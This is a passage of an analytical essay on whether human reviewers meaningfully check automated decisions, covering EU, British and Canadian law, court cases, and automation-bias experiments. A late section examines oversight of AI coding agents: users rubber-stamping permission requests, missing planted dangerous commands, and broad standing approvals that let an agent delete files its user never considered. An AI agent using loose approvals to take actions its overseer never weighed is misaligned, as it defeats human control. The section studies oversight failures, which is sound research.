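If Dora Finch lived in an EU country, the refusal she received would probably meet all three conditions. It denies her a legal entitlement, and nobody read her file. It would hardly matter whether R. Holt or anyone else reached a conclusion about her, which was the main issue in *Pintarich*.

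The agency could then refuse Finch's claim by computer only if the decision was necessary for a contract with her, she had explicitly consented, or a law authorised it and protected her interests. A benefits agency would normally need such a law. Because her answers about washing and walking are health data, the law would also have to serve a substantial public interest and include specific safeguards. The statute governing her claim doesn't mention computers, so the refusal would probably be unlawful.

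The word "solely" could make Article 22 easy to avoid. Suppose the agency hires someone to click "confirm" on 500 refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than a minute for each. If any human involvement were enough, Article 22 would no longer apply, and Finch would lose its protection.

EU data protection regulators tried to close this gap with guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch note on later court cases. According to a passage that Zwenneblog (2022) quotes, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and considers other factors in the final decision. The guidelines don't bind courts, but courts and regulators often rely on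 them.

The clerk who checked Finch's answers against the medical evidence took other factors into account, but she had no power to change the result. Under the guidelines, the refusal would still count as solely automated.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked what data the agency held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the details were trade secrets and that its clients made the actual decisions.

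The state data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU answered yes, provided the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The judges went through the three conditions in turn:

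1. The concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, because the regulation covers acts that significantly affect people as well as acts with legal effects.
2. The agency produced the score automatically by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone.
3. The score significantly affected OQ, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

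The judges asked whether the *score* was solely automated, not whether the bank's refusal was. If the score is the decision, a bank employee who looks at it afterwards cannot make that decision less automated.

The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If the law treated only the bank as making a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it. OQ could then be refused a loan without anybody having to tell her why.

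This is a good reason to impose duties on SCHUFA, but it doesn't show that SCHUFA decided whether to lend. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) a week after the judgment found it less clear that a score can be considered a decision, and noted that much depended on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks relied strongly on the scores.

The finding about reliance is also hard to interpret, because the same refusal rate can arise in two ways. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the scores, or they may be checking each applicant's income and debts and finding that the scores are usually right. A bank that does check should be able to say that it doesn't draw strongly on the score, but it would need evidence of the checks.

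If SCHUFA sends the same score to a bank that always follows it and a bank that ignores it, the score is apparently a decision only in the first case. So whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends partly on what the bank does with the score, and SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

The three criteria lead to a different conclusion from the judgment. SCHUFA had not accepted responsibility for refusing loans and expressly said that its clients decided. It also had no authority to grant or refuse loans, which only the lender could do. The process that produced the score ran without review, but the cut-off that turned a low score into a refusal was the lender's. The lender meets the first two criteria for having decided much better than SCHUFA does, at least if someone at the lender knowingly adopted the cut-off.

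Only SCHUFA could explain the score, so the judgment places the legal decision with SCHUFA rather than with the lender. This helps OQ seek an explanation from the party that can give one, but SCHUFA still cannot grant her the loan.

Something similar could happen to Finch if her agency bought a risk score from a supplier and an official with the power to grant claims nearly always followed the score. The supplier might owe her an explanation, but Holt would still be the person who could correct the refusal.

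In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice clarified what a person in this position can ask for. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the competing interests.

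### What the Amsterdam court looked for

The court in SCHUFA did not have to decide how much human review is enough, because nobody had reviewed the score. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had addressed that question eight months earlier, in one of three linked cases that London drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software checked drivers against dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's information for facts that would confirm or rule out fraud.

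On paper, Uber's procedure for closing drivers' accounts is fairly strong. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that when the drivers first sued, the dispute was mostly about whether the decisions were solely automated. The district court accepted Uber's description. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court found "meaningful human intervention" because an account could be closed only if two employees agreed.

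The appeal judges wanted evidence that the employees had done what the protocols required. For three of the four drivers, Uber did not explain how the staff had influenced the result, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases that the team had settled after talking to a driver. The judges concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words that Fountain Court quotes. (A barrister at Fountain Court, a set of London chambers, had advised the drivers' lawyer.)

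Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account. The judges thought this made it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened, so his case fell outside Article 22.

An interview is useful but limited evidence of real human involvement. One employee could interview a driver and then follow the software's recommendation. Another might study the location data for an hour, find clear evidence of fraud, and see no need to call. The ruling is better understood as about proof. Drivers can't see what happens in Kraków, so it is reasonable to expect Uber to show that its staff did more than approve the software's result.

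The other cases were about less dramatic outputs. Ola's drivers, for instance, wanted to know about the fraud scores and earning profiles the company kept on them. The court treated processes such as allocating rides, calculating fares and estimating the probability of fraud as automated decisions too. An automated decision can therefore fall under Article 22 without ending a working relationship, provided its effects are significant enough.

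Because a person had intervened in the fourth driver's case, he also lost his claim to information about automated decision-making, while the other three drivers won theirs. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to fully automated decisions. An algorithm can crucially influence a decision that a person finally makes, and whoever is affected may need an explanation just as much. In 2020 Austria's data protection authority had ordered a company to provide such information even though its decision was not fully automated.

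The drivers won the right to an explanation but did not receive one promptly. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply, and the company faced a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over account deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems temporarily suspended some drivers for suspected fraud and, according to the authority, permanently removed others for low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, says the suspensions were usually brief, and plans to appeal.

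The temporary suspensions show why the timing of a review matters. If a driver's account closes on Friday and reopens after a review on Monday, he has still lost a weekend's income because of a result that nobody examined first, even if the review was very good.

### When a court accepts the officer's word

Canadian judges have been more willing to accept that an official, rather than software, made the decision. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant challenged the refusal of a work permit, partly because the immigration department had used software called Chinook. He argued that the decision could not be called reasonable until the department explained how far the software had replaced human input.

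The Federal Court of Canada found, on the evidence, that a visa officer had made the decision. The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input but thought this irrelevant. The court had to decide whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable, and the use of software did not change either question.

He may have conceded more than he needed to. The government's evidence in an earlier case, *Ocran* (2022), described Chinook as a tool for displaying information from applications, with officers still making the decisions. If that is accurate, using Chinook is more like reading a spreadsheet than approving an algorithm's recommendation.

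The Canadian approach has some merit. A badly reasoned refusal is just as harmful when an officer writes it without help, and an applicant who receives a well-reasoned refusal may have no real complaint about the spreadsheet. The approach also lets the court avoid a long inquiry into what the officer was thinking.

But software can affect a decision without making it. If the display left out the page on which an applicant explained his ties to Iran, an officer could still write sensible reasons based on what she saw. *Barre*, the refugee case about facial recognition, shows that Canadian courts can object when an official won't engage with the possibility that software affected a decision. In *Haghshenas*, the applicant had the harder task of showing that the software mattered, while in the Amsterdam case Uber had to show that its staff had played a real part. The tasks differed partly because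 Article 22 makes human involvement an issue in itself and Canadian judicial review does not.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

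The Act therefore makes law what EU regulators had put into guidance, but it doesn't define "meaningful". A minister can make regulations specifying that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. This could make the law clearer, or it could let a government approve a weak form of review that it finds convenient.

The new articles also make such decisions easier to automate. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by computer if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, tells people about the decision, and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so they would still cover Finch's claim. For many other people, the British safeguards apply mainly after the decision has been made.

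The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said in its earlier guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. It said they also need the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. The regulator put this guidance under review after the 2025 Act passed and has been preparing a version for the new articles. The older advice still seems a sensible guide to the word "meaningful".

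### Changes to the European rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. The new text would list the circumstances in which an organisation may make a solely automated decision, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to one. It would also say that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

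An online lender could use that last change to automate a refusal that its staff could handle. But the proposal would not define "solely", so it would still be unclear whether a decision with only token human review counts as solely automated. The EU's legislators do not appear to have adopted the proposal, and the existing Article 22 applies for now.

The AI Act, a separate law of 2024 whose timetable has since changed, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used for benefits, credit and employment. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

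These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for another. The December 2027 date applies to systems used in benefits, credit and employment.

The AI Act does not require the overseer to decide each case, and a person can have the power to reverse an output without using it. The Act probably wouldn't cover Finch's program, because its definition of an AI system is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 does not exclude such software.

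An EU directive on platform work requires a human being to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also requires the people who oversee automated decisions to have the competence, training and authority to override them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

### A duty to think

Most of these rules assume that a reviewer who writes convincing reasons has thought about the case. Software that generates text makes that assumption less safe. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, argues that officials often have a duty to think which they can't hand over to a machine, even if the machine's reasons are good.

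His main example is unemployment benefits in Nevada. The state planned to use a Google service to read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. Officials hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

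That arrangement gives the referee the power to change the result, but it makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing. The referee also needs enough time to read the file. If a claimant's transcript and evidence run to 60 pages, reading them at a minute a page takes an hour. A referee who finishes in five minutes has relied on another person's or a machine's account of most of the file.

A mistake could also be hard to correct. Experts quoted in press reports warned that a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's. If the referee approves an invented fact without noticing, the court may treat it as her finding.

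Pasquale considers the obvious reply that judges and ministers have always relied on clerks. His first answer is that a clerk has some experience of the world and can understand what a refusal would do to someone, whereas generative AI only predicts the next piece of text. This is the weaker of his two answers, because how a system was trained does not determine what it can do, and functionalists would dispute the conclusion anyway.

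His second answer, which doesn't depend on what machines are like, is that some laws require the decision-maker to engage with a person's case, so even an excellent summary by a clerk is not enough. He takes this from *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. Aboriginal women had asked the government to protect the site, but would not publicly disclose their reasons for regarding it as sacred. The minister had to consider the representations people had made, but relied on a summary.

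The Federal Court of Australia held that the minister had not considered the representations. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but said the minister had to know the facts and arguments and evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel said that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

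A generated summary would fail for the same reason. But the duty has limits. It came from a statute that required one minister to consider certain material personally, and many benefits statutes let officials share the work. Pasquale also accepts that a minister does not have to read every page of a 700-page submission, and he does not think every decision needs a human to reason through it. A camera recording of a car passing a red light is enough reason for a ticket, and a computer can issue a fishing licence if a person is reasonably available to hear an appeal.

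The American support for Pasquale's view is weaker. US courts require agencies to "articulate" a satisfactory explanation. Pasquale suggests that the word implies thought, but it might equally mean that the explanation has to be clear. He acknowledges that it can be very hard to find out afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments or had a machine write the rebuttal. Adam Samaha, whose work he discusses, has considered "thoughtfulness audits", but points out that they cost money and that rubber-stamping is difficult to define.

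Still, the argument exposes a weakness in *Haghshenas*. If a court judges a decision mainly by its reasons, and software can produce good reasons, the decision can survive review even if the official considered nothing.

### When a prior review makes the decision the reviewer's

These sources can be combined into a list of five conditions for a prior review that turns an output into the reviewer's own decision, though no single law contains them all.

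| Condition | Support in law or official guidance | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | EU and British guidance expects reviewers to consider the relevant data; *Tickner* requires it where a statute says "consider" | That an ordinary official must always see more than a summary |
| Competence | EU guidelines, the platform work directive and, from December 2027, the AI Act for many systems | How much expertise a particular claim requires |
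| Time | No general minimum; very little time can be evidence that nobody considered the case | That organisations must allow enough time for every review |
| Power to change the result | EU guidelines, the platform work directive and the AI Act | That disagreeing must also be practical and free of penalties |
| Actual use of judgement | The Amsterdam ruling, *Tickner* and the British word "meaningful" | How a reviewer can prove it without contacting the person |

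Sufficient time for review has the least direct support. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a compliance company's commentary, suggests that it may affect whether a review is effective, but this is advice, not a legal rule. The best authority is *Carrascalao* (2017), an Australian case about a minister who cancelled two men's visas. He had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases and more than 700 pages of material. The court inferred that he had not properly considered the cases and set the cancellations aside.

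The largest inference is that a human made the decision because a human was involved in it. The test under Article 22 and its British successor is whether a decision was solely automated, and finding that it wasn't doesn't establish who made it. The Amsterdam court accepted that someone had intervened in the fourth driver's case, but it did not hold that the interviewer had decided to close the account.

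An official with the power to grant Finch's claim could make the refusal her own decision if, before the letter went out, she read the file, called Finch to ask about her bad days and concluded that Finch still didn't qualify. If she only glanced at the total and signed the program's draft, her signature would not show that she had used the file or her power to grant the claim.

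## Whether people who approve automated results check them

To find out whether officials check refusals like Dora Finch's before signing them, an agency might count how many they overturn. That figure is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If officials overturn 1 refusal in 100, the program may be very accurate, or the officials may be approving whatever it produces.

### What an override rate can show

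Counting overrides of wrong results and of right results separately is more informative than counting all overrides together. If 100 of a program's 1,000 refusals are wrong, a reviewer who overturns 100 refusals could have corrected every error or granted 100 claims that were rightly refused.

| Reviewer | Refusals overturned | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
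| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overturns 5% at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Overturns 60% of wrong refusals and 2% of right ones | 78 | 60 | 18 | 58 |

The random reviewer leaves more errors than the reviewer who approves everything, because most of the refusals she overturns were correct. The careful reviewer removes 42 errors. But the random reviewer overturns 5 per cent of all refusals and the careful reviewer 7.8 per cent, so an agency that looked only at the overall overturn rate could hardly tell them apart.

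A reviewer's value also depends on how accurate the program is. When 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, she reduces the number of errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. If only 3 per cent of refusals are wrong, as in the imagined audit of R. Holt's program, she has to be more than 32 times as likely. The careful reviewer is 30 times as likely, so in 1,000 refusals she would correct 18 and wrongly overturn about 19. The agency might still want her, since refusing an income to someone who can't manage alone is arguably a much worse mistake than paying someone who narrowly fails to qualify.

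This method works only if somebody knows which results were wrong. Researchers usually choose cases with known answers. An agency could ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the program's answer. Appeals are a poor guide, because many people with a good case never appeal.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering a question, they saw the answer given by an assistant built on a large language model, along with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

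Doctors switched answers 64.3 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the assistant was right. When they were right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6 per cent of the time. So they weren't approving everything, but they gave up a correct answer in about a third of those cases.

Doctors kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the assistant's wrong one, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing sources at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Still, reviewers at an agency may be misled in the same way if its software drafts refusals with references to the medical file.

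### Earlier research on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to adopt automated advice without checking it independently. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task. Students who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than students who had none. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

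An official makes an error of commission by approving Finch's refusal because the program recommended it. If the official also overlooks her bad days because the output doesn't mention them, that is closer to an error of omission.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed over-reliance on automation to how people allocate their attention. They also concluded that automation bias can affect experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

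*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had simulated the product, so these figures don't show how often radiologists go wrong with a real one.

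In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that such policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe and by letting agencies shift blame to front-line staff who have little control over the algorithms. In his view, before an agency relies on an algorithm or on human oversight of it, the agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

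### Recent experiments with professionals

The closest recent experiment to Finch's situation is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 non-profit caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were correct.

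Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96 per cent of the time scored 76.3 per cent, while those whose chatbot was right between 53 and 73 per cent of the time scored 57.1 per cent. A wrong suggestion on an easy question cut accuracy by two-thirds compared with the control group.

The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Some distrust was reasonable, since the caseworkers couldn't know how accurate their chatbot was and had been asked not to look anything up. An official with the rulebook open might do better on both counts. These caseworkers also advise applicants rather than decide claims, so the experiment doesn't show how an official would treat a draft refusal.

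Doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI still made worse diagnoses when some of its advice was wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a trial of this in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3 per cent on diagnosis, against 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points.

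That difference probably overstates the effect of deference. The comparison group received unaltered recommendations, so the doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors also lost some useful help. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

People may also check a machine less carefully than they check a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked teachers to review student work that carried a deliberately wrong mark. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Some were told that another person had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22 per cent further from the objective rating if they thought the original came from AI than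 if they thought it came from a person. The same may apply to a wrongly refused benefit, which is also a harsh result, although teachers marking essays have less paperwork to get through than people reviewing benefit claims.

The best evidence of good checking comes from child protection in the United States. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a field experiment covering 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided within minutes which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk that a child would later go into foster care. The teams consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

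Children in the families where the algorithm was available had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, even though the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers did not follow the scores mechanically. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them some searching through family history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams using the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide would have been unlawful and impractical.

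The teams had several advantages over an official reviewing draft refusals. They knew things the algorithm did not, discussed each family together, and received a score instead of a finished decision. Finch's agency would be copying this design if it gave officials the 11 points and her medical evidence and asked them what the result should be. Asking them to confirm a refusal would be closer to the experiments in which people checked poorly.

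Other results are mixed. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists mostly kept to their own judgement rather than relying on AI. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a more worrying finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

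Recent work confirms the older finding that wrong advice misleads professionals, including trained ones. It gives less support to Green's general claim that people can't oversee automated systems. The social workers did this well, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles were sometimes too sceptical. Green's proposal that agencies should test a form of oversight before relying on it seems better supported, because the results vary so much with how the oversight is arranged.

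### Doctors who signed denials in batches

Outside experiments, reviewers may not have time to look at each case. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through one review system. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, which at that speed would have taken about 100 hours in total.

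Cigna's PxDx list, short for "procedure to diagnosis", showed which diagnoses justified payment for particular tests and treatments. Software picked out claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The Cigna doctor who signed the letter had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Van Terheyden appealed, but another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, though one could hardly have been documented without a test. An outside reviewer eventually found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

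His case doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong. A low appeal rate wouldn't show that most were right, since Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. The doctors' override rate would also have revealed very little. They had the training to judge a claim and presumably the power to approve it, but no patient record to compare it with.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that its doctors could not reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and said that nobody is denied care because the review happens after treatment. Cigna has also said that 94 per cent of the claims subject to this review are paid automatically, and that its denials are less than 1 per cent of all claims.

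These are fair points about the amount of harm, but they don't show what a doctor contributed in 1.2 seconds, and neither does calling the software something other than an algorithm. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims.

On his account, the real decisions were about what to put on the list. In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage after estimating that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Somebody weighed that choice and could be asked to defend it. But many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, so a default rule alone would not have been enough. The doctor's signature on each letter suggested that a doctor had also made a decision about the individual patient.

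Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let the lawsuit go ahead in part in March 2025. He found that none of the plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, but allowed them to try again. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August, the two sides were still taking evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties asked for a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The trial was then scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

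### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent can ask its user for permission before each step, which may mean hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval.

The 97 per cent figure is ambiguous, like a low override rate, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent for commands early in a session to about 5 per cent for those that came after 50 or more requests.

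Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes would have no consequences for them, and people might be more careful with their own files. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

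Many users have stopped approving actions one at a time. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about certain commands. Its earlier study of agent autonomy, which The Decoder describes, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent after about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5 to 9 per cent. Some experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which could be a better use of their attention.

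A standing approval looks much more like a default rule than a decision about each action. Suppose a bookkeeper is tired of approving small calculations, so she lets an agent run any command in the programming language Python. The agent then uses it to delete a folder of old invoices. She decided that Python commands could run without her approval, but she never considered whether to delete the invoices. She is in the same position as whoever chose the 12-point cut-off, except that she may not know how much her rule covers. In practice, permission to run any Python command lets the agent do almost anything. Anthropic found that 43 per cent of users had written rules of roughly this kind.

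A narrow standing approval can be a well-considered decision. If a user lets an agent read the files in one folder, she can foresee nearly everything the approval permits, and she has reason to accept the consequences. Approving each action separately isn't necessarily better. Someone who clicks "approve" on the sixtieth request without reading it is acting out of habit and has formed no view about the action. A standing approval would at least have made it clear that she wasn't reviewing each request.

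Since August 2026, automatic approval with a safety check has been the default in new sessions for many users of the agent. Anthropic chose this rule for the users who never change the setting, so it is hard to argue that they knowingly accepted responsibility for whatever the check allows.

### What helps people to check

Designers can make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods in 2021 with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists the approach among the known remedies and notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

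Answering before seeing the assistant's answer does not prevent every error. The dermatology doctors did this and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the assistant wrongly disagreed. The study had no comparison group that saw the assistant's answer first, so answering first may still have prevented some errors.

A randomised trial provides some support for warnings about particular results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible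 range of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The trial did not test the two cues separately. A traffic light could also make matters worse if the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake and the rating was green.

Planting known errors among automated decisions is a good way to measure whether reviewers check them, but no published trial appears to have tested whether it makes reviewers more careful. It might, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target object. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. A reviewer of an accurate program also rarely finds anything wrong. Planted errors would make mistakes more common, although the agency would have to remove the files containing them before anyone received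 a letter.

Smaller caseloads are also untested as a remedy, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in about 7 per cent of 560 assessments, with or without time pressure. Time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger, but the study had too little data for a firm conclusion. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that the number of consecutive approvals may matter as well as the time available for each.

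Giving officials more time would also be expensive. If officials at Finch's agency spent 20 minutes on each of its 40,000 annual refusals, that would take about 13,300 hours, or roughly eight full-time staff. The agency could reduce the work by sending officials only the claims that fell one or two points short, with the medical evidence attached and the program's answer hidden. They would then read Finch's file, but they would miss someone the form had wrongly given 5 points.
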